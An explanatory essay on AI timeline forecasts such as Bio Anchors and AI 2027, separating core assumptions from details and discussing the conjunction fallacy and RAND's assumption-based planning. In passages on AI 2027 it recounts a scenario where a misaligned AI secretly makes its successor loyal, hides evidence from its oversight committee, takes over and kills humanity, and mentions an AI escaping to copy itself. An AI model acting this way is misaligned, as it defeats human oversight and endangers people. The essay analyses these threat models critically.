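# Core Assumptions and Detailed Predictions in AI Timeline Forecasts

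## What is an AI timeline forecast made of?

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone, such as taking over software engineering, replacing the best human AI researchers, or becoming artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions of AGI vary. The AI Futures Project, a group that specialises in such forecasts, defines it in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Careful forecasters give a spread of probabilities over dates and summarise it with the median, the date they think is equally likely to be too early or too late.

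Every AI timeline forecast combines many claims, some of which matter much more to its conclusion than others. A core assumption, which planners call load-bearing, is a claim that would change the conclusion if it were false. A detail is a specific prediction that could be wrong without changing the conclusion. Readers often confuse the two, partly because details are easier to remember.

Most of the examples come from four forecasts. Bio Anchors (2020), by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, estimated how much computation training an AGI would take, partly by comparison with the human brain, and when AI companies would have that much. Its forecast centred on the 2050s, which Scott Alexander no longer finds plausible, as he writes in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Situational Awareness (2024), a series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, extended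 trends in computing power and algorithms a few years ahead and concluded that AGI by 2027 was plausible. The critic Gary Marcus objects to its reliance on "straight lines on a graph", according to Future Scouting's *The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast*.

AI 2027 (April 2025) is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, also formerly of OpenAI, with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander. In it, AI automates AI research during 2027. The story then splits into two endings, and in one of them AI kills nearly everyone. The AI Futures Model (December 2025) is a quantitative model from the same group, the AI Futures Project. It forecasts both the dates of milestones and the takeoff, which is the period from the automation of AI research to superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task).

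### Four layers

AI 2027 is a good running example because it has four layers that other forecasts often merge or omit: a causal account of what drives progress, a model with numerical inputs, a probability distribution over dates, and a story with dated events.

AI 2027 describes a feedback loop. Coding agents, AI systems that program on their own, become good enough to speed up AI research. Faster research produces better agents, and the loop continues until it reaches superintelligence. The core assumptions are that AI can take over AI research and that progress becomes much faster when it does. They don't specify a year. A forecast's framing is the set of core assumptions that together explain what drives events, and this loop is the framing of AI 2027.

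A model describes the loop with numbers. One is the AI research speedup, which is how many times faster AI progress is with AI assistance than without it. In the text of AI 2027 that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the leading company reaches a speedup of 1.5 on algorithms in early 2026, so a week of work with AI produces as much progress as a week and a half without it. Another number is the time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The dates a model produces are conditional on its equations describing the process and its inputs being right. The group published two model variants alongside the story, with medians of 2027 and 2028 for a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do the work of the best human programmers.

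The forecaster then has to decide how much to trust the model. In April 2025, Lifland's own median for the superhuman coder was 2030, later than in either variant of the model, because he thought the model might be flawed or missing factors and because other methods gave later dates. The resulting spread expresses the forecaster's confidence, and a single outcome can hardly refute it, since an event with a 20% chance still happens one time in five.

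The story is the part that people read. In it, a fictional company named OpenBrain trains a system called Agent-1 in late 2025, Chinese spies steal the weights (the trained parameters) of Agent-1's successor in February 2027, and a committee votes on whether to keep racing. The story contains far more claims than the other layers, and most of them are dated to the month.

Any of these can be wrong even if the others are right. Bio Anchors is the standard example of a good causal account with bad numbers. Cotra assumed that progress follows effective compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by gains in how efficiently algorithms use it. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander finds that AI has improved in that way since 2020, but that the forecast date was still about twenty years too late. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI for a general audience, found a milder version of the problem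 in his own work. In March 2025, he argued that four drivers of progress would keep working through 2028. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that they have so far, but that his figures for them for the end of 2026 were too low.

Forecasters can also agree on future scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, and disagree on when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the example of someone who expects quick benchmark gains but still expects AGI late, because they think benchmarks are a poor proxy for it. This is a crucial difference between Lifland and the AI company Mechanize. They disagree about what drives progress toward AGI, so more benchmark scores won't settle the dispute.

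Sometimes a forecast is missing a layer, such as its probability. The AI company Anthropic has predicted extremely capable AI by early 2027 without stating a probability, so Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to infer one from the company's wording. Some of that wording, such as "we expect", suggested more than 50%. Without a stated probability, it is hard to know how much a miss should count against the forecaster.

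The story is the easiest layer to prove wrong, and its errors do the least damage to the forecast. Even if nobody ever steals OpenBrain's weights, AI can still speed up AI research inside the company. A story can also prove more accurate than a model that the same group built later. In August 2026, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model gave less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speedup of 1.7 by November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, then inferred a speedup of 1.7 from estimates by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, the year in the original story, unless developers deliberately slow down.

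### Why a story is less probable than its parts

A story is a conjunction, meaning that it comes true only if every claim in it does. The conjunction rule of probability is that P(A and B) can never exceed P(B), since every possible future containing both A and B also contains B. Adding a detail to a story therefore either lowers its probability or leaves it unchanged.

The chance that every detail in a forecast comes true falls quickly as details are added. If a forecast has ten independent details, each 80% likely, the chance that all ten come true is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. The forecaster would still get at least seven of the ten right about 88% of the time, and so would look good if each detail were scored separately.

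The details of most stories share causes, though, so they aren't independent. Suppose there is an even chance that AI progress is fast. If it is, each of the ten details has a 95% chance; if it isn't, each has a 65% chance. Each detail still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance of all ten is half of 0.95¹⁰ plus half of 0.65¹⁰, or about 31%. That is nearly three times the 11% chance if the details were independent. The chance of the whole story is highest, at 80%, when either all the details happen or none do. If some details tend to exclude others, it can fall below 11%, even to zero.

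This arithmetic doesn't make core claims unlikely, because they can come true in many ways. Suppose there are a hundred distinct stories in which AI automates AI research by 2030, with different companies, spies and elections, and each has a probability of 0.4%. No two of these stories can both happen, so their probabilities add up, and the claim has a 40% chance of being true. The claim can also turn out false in a hundred different ways. The low probability of any one story is therefore not evidence for or against the claim it contains.

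A writer who tries to avoid the problem by choosing the most likely event at every step ends up with a story that is duller than the future probably will be. Lifland explained why in an August 2026 interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. If each month has a 3% chance of something very strange happening, the most likely outcome for any single month is that nothing strange happens, but the chance of three years passing without such an event is only about 33%. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* may include too few strange events. He also recalls giving the AI's particular goals in the story a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%, simply because any specific answer would have been unlikely.

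### The conjunction fallacy

People often violate the conjunction rule when they judge what is likely. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested more than 3,000 people on dozens of problems and found that adding a detail often makes an event seem more probable. They called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

Their best-known problem describes Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. The researchers asked 142 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia which was more probable: that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more probable than the first, yet 85% chose it. When the two statements appeared in a list of eight to be ranked, 85% of doctoral students in decision science ranked the second above the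 first, compared with 89% of undergraduates. Training helped more in a version that made the comparison easier to see, but 36% of graduate students with several statistics courses still made the error. Tversky and Kahneman propose that people judge how well a description fits a type and report that fit as a probability.

In April 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 undergraduates to estimate the chances of events in the following year. Half estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and the other half estimated the chance of an earthquake in California causing a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people. The geometric mean of the estimates was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood together.

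That July they repeated the exercise with 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, many of whom used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and more than three times as high, 0.47%, for both events, although both happening cannot be more probable than the suspension alone. The gap was smaller for a question about American oil consumption, where the average was 0.22% for a 30% drop and 0.36% for the same drop with a dramatic rise in prices.

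Psychologists have since argued about how much of the Linda result comes from the way people read the question, since they may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. People in the Istanbul study could not have made a similar reading, because each group saw only one version and had nothing to contrast it with. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy*, on the forum LessWrong, relies on this point when it applies the finding to futurists and the details they add to their predictions. The Istanbul result does not show how often forecasters make this error in ordinary work, because Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to bring it out.

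They also found a way to reduce this error. When asked what share of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what share were both over 55 and had had one, 65% of respondents gave the second group the higher figure. The error rate fell to 31% when respondents first estimated how many of the men were over 55, and to 11% when they also answered in numbers of men out of a hundred. A reader of AI scenarios could do the equivalent by writing down a probability for the outcome alone before reading the story.

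### Medians, modes and the "delayed" forecast

When *AI 2027* came out, its authors' median forecasts were already later than the date in the scenario. Alexander said so on launch day in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. The team kept 2027 because it was still his modal (single most likely) year, and because changing it would have been annoying. The other authors' medians were later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast" scenario, meaning there was about a one in five chance that events would move at least that quickly.

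The modal (most likely) year in a forecast can fall well before the median when the distribution has a long tail of late dates. Suppose a forecaster gives 8% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spreads the other 47% thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the running total passes 50% only in 2029. The AI Futures Project expects its own distributions to have this shape, partly because it expects growth in computing power and the number of researchers to slow over time, which would spread late arrivals over many years.

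The difference became a news story in January 2026, after the release of the AI Futures Model. The Guardian and the Irish Examiner both ran the story under the headline "AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The article reported that autonomous coding had slipped from 2027 to the early 2030s and gave 2034 as the new horizon for superintelligence. Further down, it quoted Kokotajlo's remark that the team's timelines "were longer than 2027 when we published". In Japan, *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (Isshiki, 2026) put the postponement at about four years.

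The authors answered on 27 January in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). Some articles had implied that they were once confident of 2027. Several had set the old modal year beside the new model's output with every input at its median value, and that output can differ a good deal from the median of the model's full spread. Several had also credited Kokotajlo with dates that came from Lifland's inputs, which the model's website displayed by default. The post then listed each man's median for AGI over time:

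| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 (AI 2027 published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

So the newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved later by two or three years and Lifland's by between three and four. The newspapers made a larger error on coding, the subject of the headlines, where their comparison gave a shift of four years. Lifland's median went from 2030 for a superhuman coder to early 2032 for an Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. That is a shift of about two years, or somewhat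 more because the newer milestone is slightly easier to reach.

The authors bear some of the blame. They admit in the same post that they had not reported their old medians or their new modal year very prominently. AI 2027 also described the course of AI progress over 2027 as "roughly our median guess". In context, the phrase referred to the speed of the takeoff, which the authors thought could be up to five times slower or faster, but a reader could easily think it referred to the date. According to the comments under *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the group wrote to the publications, and the one that replied denied making a mistake.

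Corrections of this kind seem to spread poorly. In April 2026 Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* still described 2027 as the "prophesied AGI moment" and reported that the authors had pushed AGI back to between 2029 and 2032. That same month the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030. By November the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had the opposite worry. His *Quickly, There's No Time* put the chance of AI that can replace the best AI researchers in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and he feared that people were starting to treat superintelligence that year as the baseline when it was only a possibility.

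### Is a vivid story a forecast?

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a long-standing critic of claims about imminent AGI, argues in *The "AI 2027" Scenario* that AI 2027 is a work of fiction, not a forecast, and that it uses narrative technique in place of forecasting. He also cites the Linda problem. A serious analysis, he says, would set out alternative scenarios and give a probability to each unlikely step. His own rough estimate assumes eight necessary and independent steps, each with a 5% chance, for a combined probability of about 4 in 100 billion.

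That number depends almost entirely on the 5% assigned to each step. With eight independent steps, the product is 0.4% if each has a 50% chance and 17% if each has an 80% chance. Marcus knows the steps aren't independent, but assumes they are "for simplicity". An AI that can do all of a company's coding makes automated research considerably more likely, so each step's probability should be conditional on the earlier steps having happened. The product is also the probability of only one ending, in which AI has replaced humanity with docile human-like creatures. That ending could be very unlikely even if automated AI research is likely.

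Marcus's argument about dates is stronger. Many of the steps come in sequence, so if a capable research agent arrives a year late, everything after it tends to be late as well. The forecasters' own medians already allowed for some of that delay, and early results are consistent with it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put measurable progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later at about 75%. This kind of delay changes the dates but not the feedback loop.

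Marcus's other complaint is about the loop, which is a core assumption. Each agent in the story is more capable than the last, but he finds no real explanation of how anyone builds them. Training on machine-generated data works for mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers, but he doubts that it extends to questions such as the course of a war or the effect of a tariff. He rejects the story but in effect accepts part of the model, since he grants that the appendix to AI 2027 makes a decent argument that superhuman coding could arrive by 2027.

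The authors had several reasons for writing a story anyway. Lifland told AXRP that many people said AI might take over but hardly anyone had worked through how it would happen from start to finish, and that a concrete version gives others something specific to dispute. Alexander hoped it would at least get people "talking specifics about why they disagree". To some extent it did. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt called the scenario far off and published rival predictions. *Slopworld 2035* responds with a story about mediocre AI, which its author considers very unlikely but in some respects more likely than the usual doomsday scenario.

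Tversky and Kahneman's paper lends this some support. A forecast that inflation will be between 6% and 9% can be worth more than a forecast of 3% to 12%, even though the wider range is more likely to be right. They thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but misleading as the main way to judge its probability. Lifland's remaining reason relies on the use they considered misleading. He said readers find the danger more pressing and more real in a scenario than in an abstract argument. That is no doubt true, but a scenario can be convincing without being probable, as the invasion of Poland was to the Istanbul forecasters.

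Professional scenario planners usually guard against this by working in a different order. The think tank CFG, which prepared its own AI scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025, began with 25 parameters that might shape the course of AI and built several futures from them. Shell and the UN's climate panel also start from a list of drivers. AI 2027 has two endings, partly so that its authors would not seem overconfident, but the endings split only in late 2027, so readers see uncertainty about the outcome but not about the year. The year was Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. Lifland says the timeline forecast came late in the project, when moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting, and that it served mainly to explain the authors' reasoning.

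## Which assumptions carry the conclusions of AI 2027?

A forecast's core assumptions are the claims that, if false, would force its conclusion to change. This test comes from assumption-based planning, a method the research institute RAND developed for the US Army as the Cold War ended and planners could no longer prepare for one most likely future. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) calls an assumption important if an organisation would have to change its plans substantially when the assumption proved false.

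This differs from the everyday meaning of the word. The Army assumed that it would fight alongside the forces of other nations, and it had spent a great deal of money and effort preparing to do so. But it would operate in much the same way if it fought alone, so the assumption failed the test. The Army also assumed that American long-range weapons would be effective. If they weren't, its whole concept would be in serious trouble.

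The RAND team found 23 assumptions behind the Army's draft doctrine, of which 15 were explicit and 8 had to be inferred. In the sample the team published, only the unstated assumptions were arguably important. Anyone who wants to know what a forecast depends on should therefore look beyond its stated assumptions.

Dewar's 2002 book of the same title, *Assumption-Based Planning*, replaced "important" with "load-bearing" and explained the method with a plan for dinner on a restaurant patio. One load-bearing assumption is that the guest is free that evening. This assumption is fairly safe if the dinner is for a spouse's birthday, but on a first date it is vulnerable, meaning that a plausible event could overturn it within the period the plan covers. A signpost is an event or threshold that shows a vulnerable assumption is failing, such as a rain forecast on the morning of the dinner.

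Intelligence analysts have a similar exercise called the key assumptions check. They write down their current conclusion, list the premises behind it, ask why each one must be true, and keep only those the conclusion requires. They also watch lists of "indicators", which work much like signposts. Artner, Girven and Bruce, in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, found little or no evidence on whether particular techniques correct the errors they are meant to correct. In a small sample of American intelligence publications, those that used such techniques considered a wider range of outcomes, but they weren't necessarily more accurate.

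RAND designed its test for plans, so it needs two adjustments to work on a forecast. First, a failed assumption may make a conclusion less likely without refuting it. Second, the person applying the test has to decide what would happen instead. If Chinese spies don't steal OpenBrain's model in February 2027, China might still steal a later one or train its own. The person should choose the most plausible alternative, even if the conclusion still holds.

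### What a short timeline requires

Steve Newman applied much the same idea to AI 2027 soon after it came out. In *When Decades Become Days* (Second Thoughts), he names four things that must all happen for superintelligence to arrive within a few years, then adds a fifth.

AI 2027 depends most on the assumption that AI greatly speeds up its own development. Much of the work of improving AI consists of experiments, in which researchers change the training process, train a new model and check whether it is better. They have plenty of ideas but can't tell in advance which will work. Each experiment takes engineering time and computing power, and researchers then have to interpret the result.

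AI could help with all of this, and the gains would multiply. By the end of the scenario, the AI research speedup reaches about 2,500, so a day's work produces nearly seven years of progress. Newman gives an example of how this could happen, in which AI chooses experiments that are ten times as informative, learns five times more from each, avoids bugs that would have wasted half of them, and needs 25 times less computing power per experiment. The total speedup is then 10 × 5 × 2 × 25, or 2,500, compared with 100 without the reduction in computing power.

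The speedup grows in stages. Inference Magazine's *AI 2027*, a review of the scenario, gives these figures from the forecast behind the story:

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Any coding task the best engineers can do, faster and more cheaply | March 2027 | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Also match the best humans at choosing and interpreting experiments | July 2027 | 25 |
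| Superintelligent AI researcher | Far exceed the best humans at choosing and interpreting experiments | November 2027 | 250 |
| Superintelligence | Far exceed the best humans at virtually every cognitive task | April 2028 | 2,000 |

The scenario moves a little faster and reaches superintelligence in December 2027. In both cases, the pace is relative to that of humans working at the same point, when the easiest discoveries may already be gone, rather than to today's pace.

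AI 2027 turns these speedups into dates by estimating how long humans alone would need for each step and dividing by the speedup. In a rough example Lifland gave AXRP, humans would need three years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, and a speedup of five would cut that to about seven months. The Inference Magazine reviewer thinks a superhuman coder would make research between 1.2 and 3 times as fast. At those speeds, the same step would take between one year and two and a half years.

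The reviewer's reason is that researchers are already short of computing power for experiments. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its superhuman coder, but its computing power for experiments equals only about 25 high-end chips per copy. One source told the reviewer that AI companies have to test some ideas at ten or twelve scales before using them in a major training run, and that a test can take days or weeks. Adding coders would produce more experiments to run without making the chips any faster.

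Lifland now accepts much of this. He recalls that in the group's later model, even unlimited coding labour would speed up research by only about 15 times. A very fast takeoff would have to come mainly from research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. An AI with twice the research taste gets twice as much from the same chips. The core assumption is therefore that AI's research taste will improve quickly enough to outpace diminishing returns, which is a narrower claim than that AI speeds up AI research. Lifland told AXRP that essentially nobody had publicly studied how quickly research taste improves.

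Newman's next requirement is that AI's weaker abilities catch up with its stronger ones. When he wrote, AI had long been better than the average radiologist at many kinds of image analysis but still couldn't do a radiologist's job. Lifland argued that training on large coding projects would teach AI judgement, such as how to approach a problem and when to abandon a bad idea, and that this judgement would carry over to other work. If the judgement doesn't carry over, AI will take longer to automate all of AI research. Even after that, developers may need to do more work to make AI good at anything else.

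The conclusions of AI 2027 also require that AI can progress with little feedback from the real world. Newman's counterexample is Waymo, the self-driving car company, which has spent many years testing its cars on roads. It once rented a car park beside two apartment buildings in San Francisco and found that its cars honked at one another in the middle of the night, which nobody had anticipated. AI 2027's timetable leaves little room for such discoveries, so AI has to become superhuman at business strategy without much chance to run a business.

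This requirement matters much less for AI research than for everything else. An AI company can get the feedback it needs by running AI experiments on its own chips, but it can't learn about politics or manufacturing that way. AI could therefore automate AI research on schedule and still take years longer to become superhuman at everything.

The process also has to start without much help from AI. Newman thinks people underestimate how hard it is to reach the first fivefold speedup. Suppose AI instantly does 80% of an engineer's work. The other 20% takes as long as before, so the engineer is at most five times as fast. Research also depends on chips and data, so a company of such engineers would speed up by much less than that. To reach a fivefold speedup, AI would have to automate far more than 80% of AI research, or choose experiments better than the experts do. Humans would have to build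 that AI mostly by themselves, because they wouldn't yet have powerful AI to help them. The original timeline model overstated how much AI would help at this stage, and correcting the error is one reason the group's next model gave later dates.

Finally, the conclusions of AI 2027 depend on no large obstacle appearing, such as a missing ability that requires a difficult breakthrough or a major geopolitical disruption. Newman expects surprises to slow progress more often than they speed it up. He cites the Google engineer Jeff Dean's rule that a large computer system generally needs a redesign each time it grows a hundredfold. The group's model allows for unexpected delays, though Newman isn't sure it allows for enough. The RAND test is less useful here because any forecast fails if a large enough obstacle appears, and nobody can choose a signpost for an obstacle without naming it.

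Newman leaves out an assumption about money, one of the unstated kind that RAND warned about. In AI 2027, AI companies use at least 80% of their computing power for research during 2027, which has to be funded. The Inference Magazine reviewer thought the necessary revenue was unrealistic. The leading company in the scenario has revenue of about $120 billion by the second quarter of 2027, while OpenAI expected to reach $125 billion only in 2029. The objection looks weaker now that Benjamin Todd has counted $100 billion in combined annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026.

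### Four conclusions with different foundations

Newman's list is about how soon superintelligence could arrive. AI 2027 also concludes that the takeoff will be fast, that misaligned AI (AI with goals its developers didn't intend) may take over, and that the United States and China will race to build superintelligence. These conclusions don't all depend on the same assumptions.

Lifland's own argument for 2027 is that AI could automate all coding by 2026 or early 2027, and that AGI could follow within months or a year. The first claim relies mostly on growth in time horizons, but Kokotajlo originally had a simpler reason for believing it. In 2024 he thought AI was already very good at most things apart from long tasks, which require planning and noticing its own mistakes. Companies had done little training on such tasks, and he thought a few more tenfold increases might be enough.

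Lifland's steps correspond to Newman's requirements that the process start without much AI help and that AI then speed up its own development. Lifland gives less attention to real-world feedback. He argues that AI's abilities can be expected to even out because skills such as planning and correcting errors help with many kinds of task.

If Kokotajlo was wrong about long tasks, 2027 is probably too early, but the takeoff could still be fast once AI can do all the coding. However, Lifland thinks that if AI masters coding early, it probably needs less computing power and fewer new algorithms than expected, which would also make the takeoff faster. A long delay would therefore be some evidence for a slow takeoff.

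The takeover depends on the AI being misaligned, on people giving it power, and on its ability to pass its goals to its successor, but not on the year. In the story, the AI stays at OpenBrain rather than trying to escape, because leading companies control most of the world's AI chips. It secretly makes the next model loyal to itself and waits while the company and the government come to rely on its advice. A slower takeoff would give people more time to notice what it is doing.

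The takeover may also depend on how far AI can surpass humans. Newman points out that not everyone thinks AI can greatly exceed the best humans at tasks such as persuasion and forecasting, even though it does so at chess. A limit on persuasion would make the takeover harder but wouldn't rule it out. In Lifland's account, people give AI power mainly because it makes better decisions than they do, with persuasion as a possible additional reason.

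Human extinction requires the further assumption that a misaligned AI would kill everyone. Lifland thinks this is less than 50% likely, partly because keeping humans alive would take very few of the AI's resources. The biological weapons and the 2030 date of the attack are details. Lifland thinks humans in the story have already lost by the end of 2027, and the authors had no strong opinion about how long the AI would wait to attack.

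According to Inference Magazine, the race depends on two other claims: that a small lead before the takeoff becomes an enormous one, and that an enormous lead lets one country dominate the others. The reviewer doubts that speedups will become that large so soon, and expects existing weapons and deterrence to limit what AI can do for either side. But the reviewer accepts that governments might race simply because they believe a lead could be decisive. A race could therefore begin even if the takeoff turned out to be slow.

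### Removing one element at a time

The table shows how replacing one element with its most plausible alternative affects each conclusion. "Fails" means the scenario no longer gives a good reason to believe the conclusion, which could still be true for some other reason.

| Element removed | Superintelligence around 2027 | Fast takeoff | AI takeover | US-China race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The research speedup | Fails | Fails | Possible, but later and with more warning | Weaker, because small leads stay small |
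| The theft of model weights | Survives | Survives | Survives, but the US has more time for safety work | Weaker, unless China catches up another way |
| A single leading company | Survives | Probably survives | Uncertain | Survives, alongside a race between US companies |
| Misaligned goals | Survives | Survives | Fails | Survives |
| The exact months | Survives a small shift | Survives if the gaps between events stay the same | Survives | Survives if the gaps between events stay the same |

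The theft of the weights is the hardest of these to classify. In the story, it brings China within a few months of OpenBrain, which makes the committee reluctant to slow down when signs of misalignment appear. But an American rival could put the same pressure on OpenBrain. Lifland now considers a close race between several companies more likely than the single leader in the story, and he thinks the companies' distrust of one another could make the racing worse.

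AI 2027 has a single leading company because OpenAI seemed to be ahead when writing began in early 2024. With several leaders, some AIs might be aligned (pursuing the goals their developers intended) and could help watch for those that weren't. Power would also be less concentrated. But Lifland thinks the government might come to trust one company's AI above the rest, in which case a misaligned AI at that company could still take over. The table therefore marks this result as uncertain.

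AI 2027 has a second ending that drops the assumption of misaligned goals. In it, OpenBrain slows down for a few months, adopts a safer way of building AI, and succeeds in aligning it. Superintelligence still arrives, and the United States and China still make a deal through their AIs, but humans survive. Misalignment is therefore a core assumption behind the takeover, while the particular goals the story gives the AI are a detail.

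The exact dates matter least, provided they all shift together, but changing the gaps between events could matter a great deal. By September 2027, AI research in the scenario is running about 50 times faster, so a company's two-month lead equals more than eight years of research at the normal pace. If China were two months further behind at that point, the committee would face a very different choice.

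### A reader's division of core and detail

*Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'*, a post by a reader who liked the scenario, divides objections to it into "Core Disagreements" and "Minor Details". The reader often uses RAND's test without naming it. For example, the reader doubts that an AI that escaped in January 2027 could find enough servers to copy itself unnoticed, but adds that the objection hardly affects the scenario. Lifland would presumably agree, since the AI in the story takes over without escaping.

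One core disagreement is over AI 2027's speedup of 1.5 in early 2026. One reader asks why it isn't 1.1, since in their experience software companies have more trouble deciding what to build than building it. This objection is close to Newman's point about getting the process started. It now looks less serious, because the AI Futures Project estimated a speedup of 1.7 for November 2026. The reader's larger objection is to June 2027, when most of OpenBrain's human researchers can no longer contribute anything useful. The reader thinks earlier AI would need to have at least tripled productivity for that to happen, and finds the scene plausible but would put it decades later.

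The reader also doubts that AI will become vastly smarter than humans, because recent progress came largely from imitating human experts and there are no superhuman experts to imitate. A commenter replied that AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, was more than a faster version of him. That is a good answer for Go, where every game ends with a clear winner, but a weaker one for diplomacy or business, where results may take years to appear and have many causes. Newman's question about how much real-world feedback AI needs therefore applies here too.

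The reader also treats OpenBrain's dominance as a core disagreement, arguing that smaller competitors often catch up with a market leader. Another reply pointed out that "OpenBrain" is just a name for whichever company is ahead, but this doesn't explain why the leader should be so far ahead. The size of the lead has little effect on when superintelligence arrives, though it could greatly affect who controls it.

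Good signposts would make some of these disagreements easier to settle. Dewar and colleagues wrote that the main difficulty in choosing a signpost is making sure that it is unambiguous and that nobody has faked it to mislead the planners. Ambiguity is already a problem for measuring the research speedup, which METR has struggled to do now that few programmers are willing to work without AI. Deception would be a problem for detecting misaligned goals. In AI 2027, the AI knows what evidence would persuade the committee to stop and makes sure the committee never sees any.

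## Why did the Bio Anchors forecast come out so late?

Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors forecast had a median of about 2050, while current forecasts mostly fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Her date was later mostly because she expected algorithms to improve more slowly. The biological comparisons that gave the forecast its name had less effect on the date, though they attracted far more criticism. Researchers can now compare several of the forecast's inputs with measurements.

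### How Cotra reached 2050

Cotra was forecasting "transformative AI", which she defined as software that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. She took this to mean AI that would make the world economy grow by 20% to 30% a year, about ten times the current rate, if people used it wherever it was profitable. Later writers, including Scott Alexander, usually equate transformative AI with AGI.

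Her forecast date was the year a developer could first afford the computation needed to train such an AI. She measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP.

To estimate the requirement, Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, multiplied three quantities:

Training FLOP = F × H × KP^α

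F is the computation the AI performs per second when it works at human speed. Cotra estimated that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and assumed that an AI built with 2020 methods would need ten times as much, or 10¹⁶. The last term is the number of training examples, which grows with P, the number of parameters in the network (the values that training adjusts). A network that performs 10¹⁶ FLOP per second would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses, and would need roughly 10¹³ examples.

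H, the "effective horizon length", is how long the AI must work before it gets one useful piece of feedback. It is related to the time horizon but differs because it concerns training. It might be a second for predicting the next word of a text and years for learning to run a research programme. If H is about eight hours, or 3 × 10⁴ seconds, multiplying the three central values gives 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Cotra used ranges instead of single values, and her answer was about ten times higher.

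Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty. She therefore divided the brain comparison into short, medium and long horizons, and added three other comparisons:

| Basis of the estimate | FLOP needed with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Computation by one brain over a human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
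| Brain-sized network, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback after weeks or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Computation by all animal brains over the course of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of the above | – | 10% |

The last row, as Epoch AI explains, allows for the possibility that every comparison gives far too low a figure.

Cotra then projected how much computation developers could afford. She expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years, and spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of about 1% of the largest economy's GDP. She also expected better algorithms to halve the amount of computation required every two to three and a half years, depending on the comparison. Because her estimate of the requirement was a probability distribution, she could calculate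 the probability that developers could afford enough computation in each year.

The result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Alexander's 2022 essay *Biological Anchors*. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 and thought other reasonable inputs could put it anywhere from 2040 to 2080. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she recalled that these figures were close to her overall view at the time, which included about a 15% chance by 2036.

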